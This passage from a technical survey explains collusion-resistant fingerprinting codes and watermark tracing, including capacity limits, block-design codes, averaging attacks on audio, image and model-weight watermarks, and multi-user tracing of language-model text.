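They have to write a 0 in position 4 and a 1 in position 5. For the other four positions, *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (2014) lists the strategies that researchers usually consider. The table shows their effect on the symmetric score. (The paper has the colluders write a 1 whenever they can, which is the mirror image of "always 0".)

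| Strategy | What they write where they differ | Pirate copy | Alice | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | the more common symbol | 010011 | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Minority | the less common symbol | 101010 | +2.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Always 0 | a 0 | 000010 | +0.5 | −1 | +3.5 |
| Coin flip | either symbol, equally often | varies | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Interleaving | the symbol of a random member | varies | +0.5 | +1.33 | +1.17 |

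The last two rows give average scores. Each strategy changes how the points are divided among the three colluders, but their total stays at 3. Similarly, no strategy changes a coalition's expected total under arcsine biases.

But the symmetric score ignores some of the evidence. Suppose ten colluders always write 0 where they can, and the distributor has set every bias to 0.9. A 1 then appears in the pirate copy only where all ten hold a 1, which happens at 35 percent of positions. At each of these positions, the distributor can clear every user who has a 0, which is about a tenth of the innocent users. After 600 positions, the chance that any of a million innocent users is still under suspicion is below one in a thousand, while all ten colluders remain under suspicion. The same test would be useless against interleaving, because it would clear each colluder after about a dozen positions.

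*Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) works out the code length against particular strategies when the distributor can prepare for them. Against coin flips, for example, it is

$$\ell = \frac{4c}{(\ln 2)^2}\,\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ten colluders, a million users and ε = 0.001, the large-coalition formulas give these lengths:

| Strategy | Positions needed | Growth with c |
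|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or minority | 431 | c |
| Majority | 651 | c |
| Coin flip | 1,725 | c |
| Interleaving | 4,145 | c² |

Interleaving is by far the hardest strategy to trace. Each of the c colluders supplies, on average, only 1/c of the pirate copy's symbols. The copy also has a 1 at each position with the same probability as any user's codeword, so its pattern of ones and zeros looks like an ordinary user's.

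### The value of the game

The distributor needs log₂ n bits of information to identify one user out of n, or about 20 bits for a million users. The fingerprinting capacity is the largest number of these bits per position that a code can deliver reliably as its length grows, whatever the colluders do. Dividing log₂ n by the capacity gives the length of the shortest possible code.

Suppose there are two colluders and the code's symbols are chosen by fair coin flips. Each symbol in the pirate copy is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has one bit of uncertainty. The colluders' symbols agree at about half of the positions, and someone who knew both symbols could predict the pirate copy there. If the colluders flip a coin wherever their symbols differ, the other half remains unpredictable. Each position therefore gives, on average, half a bit of information about the pair. Identifying both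 people takes about 2 log₂ n bits for n users, so the capacity is a quarter of a bit per position, and a code for a million users needs about 80 positions.

*Fingerprinting Codes* (Amiri, 2010), which includes joint work with Tardos, solves the game numerically for up to seven colluders. The code lengths below follow from those results. They assume a million users and include no margin for a particular ε.

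| Colluders | Best biases | Best chances of writing a 1, from no ones to all ones | Positions | 2c² ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0, 50, 100% | 80 | 111 |
| 3 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0, 38, 62, 100% | 204 | 249 |
| 4 | 0.23, 0.77 | 0, 27, 50, 73, 100% | 366 | 442 |
| 5 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0, 23, 36, 64, 77, 100% | 590 | 691 |
| 7 | 0.13, 0.5, 0.87 | 0, 16, 26, 44, 56, 74, 84, 100% | 1,186 | 1,354 |

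The colluders' best replies are already close to interleaving, which for four colluders would be 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The last column is the limit for large coalitions, which Huang and Moulin proved in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games*. They also showed that the game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, so it doesn't matter which side has to commit first.

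Their argument is easiest to follow with the angles from which Tardos draws his biases. Let the bias be $p = \sin^2 r$, and let the colluders write a 1 with probability $\sin^2 s$ when a share p of them hold a 1. In a large coalition the share of ones is close to the bias, and the information per colluder comes to about

$$\frac{1}{2c^2\ln 2}\left(\frac{ds}{dr}\right)^2.$$

The colluders want s to change slowly as r changes. But the marking assumption requires s to be 0 degrees when r is 0 and 90 degrees when r is 90, so the slope must average 1 over the whole range. If the distributor draws r evenly, the average of the squared slope is smallest when the slope is 1 throughout. That gives s = r, which is interleaving. If the distributor favoured some angles, the colluders could keep the slope low there and make up the difference elsewhere. And if the colluders interleave, every bias yields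 the same information, so the distributor gains nothing by abandoning the arcsine distribution. The capacity is therefore about $1/(2c^2\ln 2)$ bits, and the minimum length is

$$\ell \approx 2c^2\ln n.$$

This derivation assumes that the colluders' probabilities follow a smooth curve as the coalition grows. Huang and Moulin point out that the upper and lower bounds that give the final value hold without it.

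With the usual allowance for error, ln n becomes ln(n/ε), and the film service with a million subscribers needs 4,145 positions against ten colluders, compared with 10,226 for the symmetric score. Even 4,145 positions take about ten hours of video, so no improvement in tracing will fit the code into a two-hour film with two versions of each mark.

The limit depends on keeping the biases secret. If the colluders know them, the capacity falls to $2^{-(c-1)}/c$, and ten colluders among a million users would require about 102,000 positions instead of the 2,763 given by 2c² ln n. Huang and Moulin use this need for secrecy to explain the arcsine distribution, which statisticians know as the one that makes a bias hardest to estimate from a few coin flips. Colluders who interleave are in effect estimating the bias from their own symbols and flipping a coin with the estimated bias.

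This limit applies to catching at least one colluder. Huang and Moulin show that the capacity for catching all the colluders is the same if they contribute equally.

### Tuning the score

A distributor can get closer to the limit by scoring each position according to how much more likely the pirate copy's symbol is if the user is guilty. If c colluders interleave, a guilty user's symbol goes into the copy with probability 1/c, and otherwise the copied symbol comes from somebody else. Taking logarithms of the ratio of probabilities gives the score

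$$\begin{cases} \ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{1-p}{cp}\right) & \text{for a match on a 1,}\\[2ex] \ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{p}{c(1-p)}\right) & \text{for a match on a 0,}\\[2ex] \ln\!\left(1-\dfrac1c\right) & \text{for a mismatch.}\end{cases}$$

The table compares it with the symmetric score for ten colluders, at positions where the pirate copy has a 1.

| Bias | User has a 1: symmetric | Tuned | User has a 0: symmetric | Tuned |
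|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | +2.39 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.10 | −1 | −0.11 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | +0.001 | −9.95 | −0.11 |

The two scores use different scales, so only the proportions within each matter. Under the symmetric score, a user with a rare 0 loses nearly ten points if the pirate copy has a 1 there. This penalty is far too large and helps colluders avoid accusation, because a colluder's rare symbol will usually be missing from the copy. The tuned score subtracts the same small amount for every mismatch. It also rewards a match on a very rare symbol about 25 times as much as a match where both symbols are equally likely, compared with ten times under the symmetric score.

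A distributor who doesn't know the colluders' strategy can tune the score to interleaving, the hardest strategy to trace. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Laarhoven, 2019) reports that improved decoders (tracing procedures) reach the minimum code length of 2c² ln n for large coalitions.

### Testing groups of users

Scoring users one at a time wastes information when coalitions are small. In a fair-coin code, two innocent users hold the same symbol at half the positions, and the pirate copy has a different symbol at half of those. To have made the copy together, they would have had to break the marking assumption at a quarter of all positions, which rules them out as a pair even if each looks fairly suspicious alone. A joint decoder tests groups in this way, while a simple decoder tests users individually. For two colluders among a million users, the shortest possible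 code has 80 positions with a joint decoder and 106 with a simple decoder.

Amiri's joint decoder checks every group of c users. For each group, it works out the strategy its members would have needed to produce the pirate copy. It rejects the group if that strategy breaks the marking assumption, or if the members' symbols combine in proportions that the biases make unlikely. In a group that passes, it finds the smallest subset whose symbols give enough information about the copy and accuses its members. The chance of accusing an innocent user shrinks exponentially as the code gets longer, even if the real coalition has more than c members.

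Testing groups of users is difficult because there are so many groups. A million users form 500 billion pairs and about $3 \times 10^{53}$ groups of ten. Amiri found a method for two colluders whose running time grows only in proportion to n, with no loss of capacity, and a faster method for larger coalitions that needs a slightly longer code. There is also less reason to test groups when coalitions are large, because against interleaving, Huang and Moulin's limit for a simple decoder approaches the limit for a joint decoder as c grows. Their numerical results for small coalitions show that colluders who expect a simple decoder have a better strategy than interleaving.

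Even simple decoding takes time proportional to the number of users, which matters if a broadcaster wants to cut off a pirate during a live match. Laarhoven speeds it up by treating codewords as points in space. Each 0 in a codeword becomes −1, and each symbol in the pirate copy becomes plus or minus $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a number that ranks users just as the symmetric score does. High scorers are the points in nearly the same direction as the pirate copy, and fast methods for finding such points already exist in image and text search. The distributor sorts the codewords into buckets by direction in advance, and scores only the users whose buckets match the pirate copy.

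In a test with 100,000 innocent users and three interleaving colluders, the search needed about 5,800 score calculations instead of 100,000, a 17-fold reduction, but used about twice the memory. It found only 31 percent of the colluders, roughly one per trial and sometimes none. The saving shrinks quickly as the number of colluders c grows. With no extra memory, search time grows as $n^{0.75}$ for two colluders and $n^{0.97}$ for six. This is because the colluders' scores in a large coalition are barely higher than everyone else's, so the search can't pick them out as near neighbours.

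### Marks that nobody can read

The 2c² ln n limit makes no allowance for marks lost to compression or cropping. Let η be the share of positions at which random damage makes the mark unreadable. If the extractor reports a blank there, the distributor can leave those positions out. The coalition's average total and the variance of an innocent user's score both fall by a factor of 1 − η, so the code must be

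$$\frac{1}{1-\eta}$$

times as long. If the extractor can't recognise the damage and returns a random bit, the coalition's total falls just as much but the innocent user's variance doesn't fall at all. The penalty is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-\eta)^2}.$$

With 20 percent of the marks unreadable, the code has to be 25 percent longer in the first case and 56 percent longer in the second. Misreading 10 percent of the marks requires the same code length as replacing 20 percent with random bits, because half of the random bits are correct by chance. At that error rate, repeating every mark until misreadings became rare made the code 17 times as long, so the code can be much shorter if the scoring tolerates the errors instead.

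Deliberate damage is worse. If colluders could blank exactly the positions where they all agree, their total would average zero. In a film they can't find them, but a code that has to withstand any choice of blanks must allow for it. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, use such a code by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery. Its length is proportional to

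$$\frac{(c\ln c)^2\,\ln n}{1-\eta}\,\lambda,$$

where a larger λ makes failure less likely. The extra factor of (ln c)² is about 5 for ten colluders, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the constant in front is very large.

### Tracing text from several accounts

Cohen and colleagues apply the code to text from a language model. The provider keeps the model and gives each user text that carries that user's codeword. In one example, three users write a legal brief together, each borrowing passages from their own ChatGPT conversations, and the provider wants to identify at least one of them.

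They start from a watermark that can only show whether a text came from the model. It depends on a secret key, and nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text. The provider uses it as follows:

1. It creates two keys for each position of the codeword, one for a 0 and one for a 1.
2. As the model writes for a user, the provider picks a random position for each block of text, a stretch with enough unpredictability to hold a watermark. It marks the block with the key for the user's symbol at that position.
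3. To read a suspect text, it tries all the keys. A position reads as 0 or 1 if the matching watermark turns up, and as a blank if neither does.
4. It runs the tracing procedure on the result.

Here the cryptography enforces the marking assumption. If all the colluders have a 1 at some position, the model has never written anything for them with the key for a 0 there, and they cannot forge such a passage themselves. They can only leave out the relevant blocks. Colluders who contribute equal amounts of text also come close to interleaving unintentionally, since each block carries the symbol of whoever supplied it.

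Blanks are unavoidable because the positions are random. With 1,000 positions, about 700 blocks are enough to fill half of them, but filling all of them takes about 7,500 blocks on average. Cohen and colleagues found that a code that tolerates blanks therefore needs less text in the long run, even though its codewords are longer.

Tracing colluders still requires a lot of text. Each block carries one symbol, so the colluders' text must contain at least as many blocks as the shortest code has positions. For a million users, that is about 80 blocks for two colluders and 2,800 for ten. If a block took 100 words, tracing two colluders would require 8,000 words of the model's output, and tracing ten would require 280,000, though a single surviving block is enough to show only that the text came from the model. The guarantee also relies on a watermark that users cannot detect. For weaker watermarks,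 Cohen and colleagues could prove the guarantee only if the suspect text contains nearly everything the model wrote for the colluders.

More recent work has not lowered these limits. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, calculate how much text it takes to attribute a passage to one of N users when the watermark leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. The answer is about

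$$\frac{\ln N}{h}$$

tokens, where h is the average unpredictability of a token in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At one nat per token, a million users would need about 14 tokens, or 21 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anybody falsely. But the result is for text by a single user, and the decoder that achieves it needs the text to be exactly as the model wrote it. Li and colleagues leave edited text as an open problem, and they describe a related bound in the paper as the single-user case of Moulin's work on fingerprinting. The factor of c² for coalitions remains.

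## Averaging marked images, sound and video

Each position of a binary code reads as a 0, a 1 or a blank in the pirate copy. Averaging copies of a picture or a recording can also leave a mark present but weaker, for example at a tenth of its original strength. Whether the distributor can still trace the copy depends on how weak a mark can get before noise hides it.

### Adding a faint pattern and finding it again

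A picture or a recording is a list of m numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sound samples. If x is the original list, the distributor gives user j the copy

$$y_j = x + s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is a faint pattern that looks like noise. To search a suspect copy for it, the distributor subtracts the original, multiplies each remaining number by the corresponding number in the pattern, and adds up the products. The sum is called the correlation.

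Suppose the pattern randomly raises or lowers each of 10,000 values by one step. The distributor subtracts the original from the user's copy, multiplies each difference by the corresponding value of the pattern, and adds up the products. With the user's own pattern every product is 1, so the sum, called the correlation, is 10,000. With another user's pattern the products are randomly 1 or −1, and their sum is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 100. If compression adds noise of about ten steps to each value, the noise in the correlation has a standard deviation of about 1,000. The right pattern still stands out by ten standard deviations, although no single value reveals it. A distributor who doesn't have the original must treat the picture itself as noise.

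### What averaging does to the patterns

If k colluders average their copies, they get

$$\bar y = x + \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j.$$

When k colluders average their copies equally, the original keeps its full strength and each colluder's identifying pattern falls to 1/k of its strength. The colluders could use unequal weights, but those who contributed more would run a higher risk of being identified.

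The average is also closer to the original than any of the copies that went into it. Suppose the patterns are orthogonal (the correlation between any two is zero) and each has energy E, the sum of its squared values. The squared distance from the average to the original is then $k\cdot E/k^2 = E/k$, compared with E for each copy. *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, by Trappe, Wu and Liu, also gives the distance from the mixed pattern to an individual user's pattern, which is $\sqrt{E(k-1)/k}$ for a colluder and $\sqrt{E(k+1)/k}$ for anyone else. The table gives all distances as multiples of √E.

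| Copies averaged | Strength of each pattern | Distance to original | Distance to a colluder's pattern | Distance to an innocent user's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

Without noise, the distributor could still measure a pattern at 1 percent of its strength. So the colluders add noise, and averaging has given them room for it. They can add noise with energy E(1 − 1/k) and end up no further from the original than they started. Each colluder's correlation then stands out from the noise by

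$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{k(k-1)}} \approx \frac{\sqrt m}{k}$$

standard deviations. The luckiest of n innocent users reaches about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the colluders disappear among the innocent once k is about $\sqrt{m/(2\ln n)}$. With 10,000 values and a million users, that takes 19 people. Solving for m gives 2k² ln n, the same expression as Huang and Moulin's minimum length for a binary code.

### A limit for every scheme of this kind

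Orthogonal patterns are only one way of marking a signal. Ergun, Kilian and Kumar (1999), in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks*, showed that averaging and adding noise defeats every other way too, with a number of colluders of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\ln m}}.$$

In this model, every marked copy lies within some Euclidean distance r of the original, and the pirate copy is worthless if it lies much further away. The colluders are a random group of users. The distributor may choose any marks and any tracing procedure, and may use the original and all the marked copies.

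The proof replaces one colluder, as Peikert and colleagues later did for binary codes. Suppose Alice is the colluder whom the distributor accuses most often. If somebody else takes her place, the average of k copies moves by at most 2r/k, because no two copies are more than 2r apart. Let the colluders add normally distributed noise of standard deviation εr/√m to every value. The two averages are then at most

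$$\frac{2\sqrt m}{\varepsilon k}$$

standard deviations apart. When this number is small, a distributor who accuses Alice when she took part will sometimes accuse her when she didn't.

For example, let m be 10,000, k be 264 and ε be one half. The noise leaves the pirate copy at most 12 percent further from the original than the distributor's marks are allowed to be, and the two averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If the distributor accepts a one-in-a-million chance of accusing Alice falsely, no test can identify her in more than about 1 in 1,700 cases, even if the distributor knows the other 263 names. The chance of identifying at least one of the 264 is at most 16 percent. The proof shows only how the limit grows with m, and an actual scheme can fail against far fewer people, as the estimate of 19 suggests.

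The colluders don't need to know how the scheme works, apart from how much noise to add. Ergun and colleagues concluded that keeping a scheme secret is a very weak defence, although the colluders do have to find out which numbers in a real file carry the marks. The researchers also conceded that Euclidean distance is not always a good measure of quality.

In general, a much stronger attack is not possible. Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues (1998), in *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks*, proved that if the patterns are normally distributed, colluders need on the order of $\sqrt{m/\ln n}$ copies to have a reasonable chance of erasing any mark. According to Ergun and colleagues, that result needs a special assumption about the original documents or a restricted class of attacks.

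Under the marking assumption, colluders can write anything they like, but only where their copies differ, whereas in the model used for images, sound and video they can change every value slightly. Ergun and colleagues thought the two models could not be compared directly. In both, however, resisting twice as many colluders takes about four times as much material.

### One pattern for each user

With orthogonal patterns, an innocent user's correlation stays near zero whichever copies the colluders average. But at most m patterns of length m can be mutually orthogonal, so a million users need patterns at least a million numbers long.

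Testing every pattern also takes time. Trappe and colleagues shortened the search by dividing the patterns into two halves, adding up each half, and correlating the suspect copy with each sum. They split a half again only if its correlation was high. Finding four colluders among 1,024 users takes at most 70 correlations with this method. The early tests are the least reliable, because correlating with a sum of 512 patterns produces about 23 times as much noise as correlating with one pattern.

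### Codes built from block designs

The distributor can use fewer patterns if users share them. It takes ℓ orthogonal patterns $u_1, \dots, u_\ell$ and gives each user a codeword of ℓ bits. Each user's copy contains every pattern, with $u_i$ added if the $i$-th bit of the codeword is 1 and subtracted if it is 0.

When k colluders average their copies, the pattern for a given bit keeps its full strength only if they all have a 1 in that bit. A single 0 among them reduces it to (k − 2)/k or less. If the distributor reads only full strength as a 1, averaging produces the logical AND of the colluders' codewords. *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, by Trappe, Wu, Wang and Liu, introduced anti-collusion codes, in which every group of up to c users shares a different set of 1s.

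They constructed the codes from balanced incomplete block designs. Such a design is a collection of equal-sized sets of points, called blocks, in which every pair of points occurs together in the same number of blocks (one, in the simplest designs). Each point stands for a position in the codeword and each block for a user, whose codeword has a 0 at the points in their block and a 1 everywhere else.

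A small example has nine points in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The blocks are the three rows, the three columns and the six diagonals, which wrap around at the edges (2, 6, 7 is one). This gives twelve blocks of three points, and each pair of points lies in exactly one block. Twelve users can therefore share nine patterns. Alice has the top row, Bob the left column and Carol the diagonal 1, 5, 9.

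| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strength after Alice and Bob average | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read as | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A 1 survives at positions 5, 6, 8 and 9, which clears everyone with a 0 at any of them. Carol has a 0 at position 5, so she is innocent. The zeros are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and only Alice's and Bob's blocks fit inside this set. This works for any two colluders because two blocks share at most one point. A pair can therefore cover at most two of the three points in an innocent user's block, and a 1 at the third point clears that user. In general, blocks of c + 1 points protect against c colluders.

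Three colluders can defeat the small code. If the holders of the three rows average their copies, every pattern is left with a third of its strength. The holders of the three columns would get exactly the same result, so even a perfect measurement can't distinguish the two groups.

With blocks of four points, 112 patterns are enough for 1,036 users and three colluders, and the distributor can name all three. The number of patterns grows with the square root of the number of users, though, while the length of a Tardos code grows only with the logarithm. For a million users and ten colluders, a block design would need about 10,500 patterns if a suitable one exists, slightly more than the 10,226 positions of the Tardos code, which doesn't rely on the colluders averaging. *Statistically secure anti-collusion code design for median attack robustness for practical fingerprinting* lists the small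 number of users and a weakness to other linear combinations of copies as faults of the earlier codes. (The DeepMarks scheme puts block-design codes in the weights of neural networks.)

Noise causes errors with fewer colluders than these counts suggest. The distributor has to distinguish full strength from zero when there are two colluders, but from 80 percent when there are ten. Trappe and colleagues simulated a code with 16 patterns and 20 users, three of whom averaged random signals of 10,000 values. Raising the threshold for a 1 caught more colluders but also put more innocent users under suspicion, because the procedure clears fewer users when it detects fewer 1s. A later book chapter, *Anticollusion-coded (ACC) fingerprinting*, therefore includes a procedure without thresholds. It adds suspects one at a time, choosing the user who best explains the measured strengths, and stops when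 another suspect no longer improves the fit.

### Using the exact averages

Reading every partial strength as a 0 discards information. For example, if a third of the colluders have a 1 at some position, there must be at least three colluders. In *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025) designed a "soft tracing algorithm" that uses such fractions, then looked for codes on which it works. Their example has five users and four positions, where a 1 means that a pattern is present and a 0 means that it is absent.

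| User | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 |
| 2 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0011 |
| 4 | 1001 |
| 5 | 0000 |

Users 1, 2 and 3 average their copies, and the distributor measures (0, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Tracing then goes as follows:

1. The largest denominator is 3, so there are three colluders.
2. The first position is 0, so no colluder has a 1 there. This clears user 4.
3. Someone has a 1 in the last position. Among the remaining users only user 3 does, so user 3 is guilty.
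4. Subtracting user 3's share and rescaling gives (0, 1, 1/2, 0), the average of the other two colluders.
5. Both of them have a 1 in the second position, which clears user 5. Users 1 and 2 remain.

The algorithm needs a code in which every permitted coalition includes a colluder who has, at some position, a symbol that no other uncleared user has there. Jiang and colleagues prove that this requirement is weaker than those of several older codes, so a code of the same length can serve more users. The running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of colluders, positions and users.

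The proof assumes equal weights and exact measurements. To count up to three colluders, the distributor must distinguish 1/3 of a pattern's strength from 1/2. Counting up to ten can require distinguishing 1/10 from 1/9, a gap of about 1 percent of the pattern's strength, so noise could easily make the count wrong.

### Averaging two recordings

Newer systems use one neural network to hide a string of bits in a recording and another to read it back. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 300 ten-second recordings of Mandarin and English speech. Four of the systems hide 16 bits, and the fifth, TimbreWM, hides 10. The researchers made copies of each recording for two, three, five or eight users, checked that the system could read each copy correctly, and averaged the copies. They counted tracing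 as a failure if the system returned a string that belonged to none of the colluders.

| System | Failure, two copies | Failure, eight copies | Framing a chosen user, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 99.0% | 100.0% | 43.6% |
| WavMark | 96.7% | 99.3% | 54.4% |
| TimbreWM | 87.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| VoiceMark | 93.7% | 98.7% | 0.6% |
| WMCodec | 99.7% | 99.7% | 1.3% |

The averages sounded nearly the same as a single marked copy by two standard measures. Shifting one of five copies by up to 50 milliseconds, or compressing the copies first, still left an average failure rate above 96 percent.

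A simple calculation predicts most of this. Suppose two colluders have random 16-bit strings, and the decoder picks either colluder's bit at random wherever the strings differ. The result matches one of the two strings with probability $2\times(3/4)^{16}$, or 2 percent. For 10-bit strings it is 11 percent. These systems use every possible string as an identity and have no tracing code, so a single wrong bit points to somebody else. Liu and colleagues count each string as a user, but a seller with 1,000 customers would use only 1.5 percent of the 16-bit strings, so most wrong readings would match nobody.

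In the framing test, the colluders knew their own strings and those of the possible victims, and chose unequal weights to push each bit towards the victim's. They didn't need to query the decoder. The researchers tried only the ten most promising victims for each recording, so the success rates don't apply to an arbitrary person. Framing worked on the three systems that read each bit directly. VoiceMark and WMCodec first recover a hidden category and then convert it into bits, which made the result of mixing hard to control.

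VoiceMark also breaks the marking assumption. In tests that mixed two copies whose strings differed in one bit, AudioSeal returned one of the two strings in 299 of 300 trials, but VoiceMark often returned a third when the weights were nearly equal. Bits that were the same in both copies had therefore changed. A fingerprinting code for such a system would have to tolerate errors at these undetectable positions.

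As a first defence, Liu and colleagues rejected readings whose bits were decoded with low confidence. This screen kept about 95 percent of readings from single copies. It rejected every equal-weight average of eight copies for the three direct systems, 78 percent for VoiceMark and 88 percent for WMCodec. It also cut successful framing of innocent users to 4.4 percent or less, but it doesn't identify colluders.

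### Directions instead of short strings

*Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) describes VectorMark, an image-marking system that gives each user a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space, where random directions are almost orthogonal. One neural network adds a faint pattern for the user's direction to the image, and another recovers a direction from a suspect copy. The distributor compares the recovered direction with every registered user's direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones.

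Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the colluders' directions, each of length 1. Their sum has length √k, so its similarity to any one of them is

$$\frac{v_j\cdot(v_1+\dots+v_k)}{\sqrt k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}.$$

When k colluders average their copies, each colluder's pattern falls to 1/k of its original strength, while the mixture of patterns falls to 1/√k. Cosine similarity measures each pattern relative to the mixture, so it falls only to 1/√k. For ten colluders the similarity should be 0.316, and Nurlanov and colleagues measured 0.285 on average. With a million registered users, a threshold of 0.174 keeps the chance of accusing at least one innocent user at about 1 percent.

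| Colluders averaging | Share of colluders found | Trials that named all the colluders and nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| 15 | 93.6% | 52.1% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 0.7% |

The last column applies a stricter standard than catching one colluder.

Of the two 2026 results, only the failure of the audio systems depends on how the system encodes identity. The 1/√k signal exists for any set of nearly orthogonal patterns, including those made from long random bit strings. Nurlanov and colleagues looked for the users whose strings best matched the output of ChunkySeal, an image system that hides 1,024 bits, and identified all five colluders and no one else in 92.3 percent of trials. They never did so with TrustMark, which hides 100 bits.

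Rounding the output to bits harms identification more as the coalition grows. With ten colluders, rounding reduced the rate of exact identification in this comparison from 97.4 to 62.4 percent for VectorMark and from 44.1 to 0.2 percent for ChunkySeal.

If the neural networks preserved directions perfectly, VectorMark could find about 1,024/(2 ln 10⁸), or 28, colluders among a million users. This estimate ignores noise, which is why the general limit grows only with the square root of the length. Colluders who know how the system works can do better than adding random noise. In one attack, ten colluders compared their copies to estimate where the patterns lie, then removed part of the averaged image there. At half strength, this cut exact identification to 8.3 percent but damaged the image more visibly. Running an average of five copies through the image generator Stable Diffusion removed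 every trace of the colluders but changed the picture considerably.

An attacker with access to the marking network and an innocent user's key can frame that user. When Nurlanov and colleagues added an innocent user's pattern to averages of five copies, the system accused that user in all 1,000 trials and never accused any of the five colluders.

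## Averaging the weights of marked models

Colluders who average their films change the same brightness values from which the distributor reads the marks. With AI models, they average the weights, but the distributor may see only the model's outputs, such as pictures or labels. The whole network lies between the weights and the outputs, so a mark that all the colluders' copies share might not survive averaging. It does survive in most of the schemes discussed here, but averaging still defeats several of them because their fingerprints are short random strings and the distributor accuses anyone who matches well enough.

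### Marks that the owner reads from the weights

Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, read the marks from the weights directly. They used the block-design codes that Trappe and colleagues had developed for pictures. To mark a copy, they train the finished network for a few more rounds with an extra term in the loss,

$$\gamma \cdot \mathrm{MSE}(f_j,\, Xw),$$

where w is a list of weights from one layer, X is a secret random matrix, $f_j$ is the pattern for user j, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The training nudges the weights until Xw is close to the user's pattern. The number γ sets how strongly this counts against the network's ordinary task.

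Multiplying by X is a linear operation, so averaging the weights of k copies averages the patterns too:

$$X\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k w_j\right) = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k f_j.$$

When marked models are averaged, the marks behave as they would in an averaged image, regardless of the rest of the network, and the theory of block designs applies unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. Their code had 31 positions for 31 users and blocks of six, and should withstand five colluders. They drew 10,000 random coalitions of each size. In coalitions of up to five, they identified every colluder and accused nobody else. In larger coalitions, the share of colluders they identified fell and then levelled off at 19.35 percent, the share expected from accusing six of the 31 users at random. Neither further training without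 the extra term nor setting 99 percent of the parameters to zero changed the limit of five. The marks did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy.

The rates were nearly the same for both classifiers, as expected if the code alone determines them. The scheme's obvious weakness is that the distributor needs the pirate's weights, and a pirate who runs the model on a private server and sells only its output has no reason to provide them.

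### Marks in every picture

Stable Signature, which Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues presented in 2023, marks an image generator in a way that can be read from a picture alone. A generator such as Stable Diffusion first produces a compressed description of a picture, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. Stable Signature changes the decoder so that every picture contains a 48-bit string.

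Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, objected that anyone who holds the model can replace the marked decoder with a clean one, since several are freely available. They put the marks into the U-Net, the part of the generator that holds most of what it has learned. Their mark is a low-rank correction to the weights, a product ASB of three matrices. A and B are the same for every user, and the fingerprint is in the middle matrix:

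$$S = \mathrm{diag}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} b_i v_i\right).$$

Here $b_i$ is the user's i-th bit and $v_i$ is a list of numbers for that position. The distributor can make a new copy by changing the bits, without further training.

Feng and colleagues averaged the weights of two model copies marked with different bit strings, generated pictures with the result, and read the bits. The table gives the average bit value, which is the share of 1s.

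| | Second copy has a 0 | Second copy has a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First copy has a 0 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| First copy has a 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Where the two copies agree, the reading is wrong 3 or 4 percent of the time, which is no worse than the error rate of about 4 percent for a single copy. Where they disagree, the reading is close to a coin flip. Feng and colleagues recognised this as the marking assumption and found it interesting that their scheme satisfied it, since they had not designed it to. They add that the Stable Signature researchers had reported the same behaviour.

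The formula for S helps explain the result. Because S changes linearly with the bits, the average of two copies is exactly the copy that the distributor would get by setting each disputed bit to one half. The shared bits remain 0 or 1.

### How much of a 48-bit fingerprint is left

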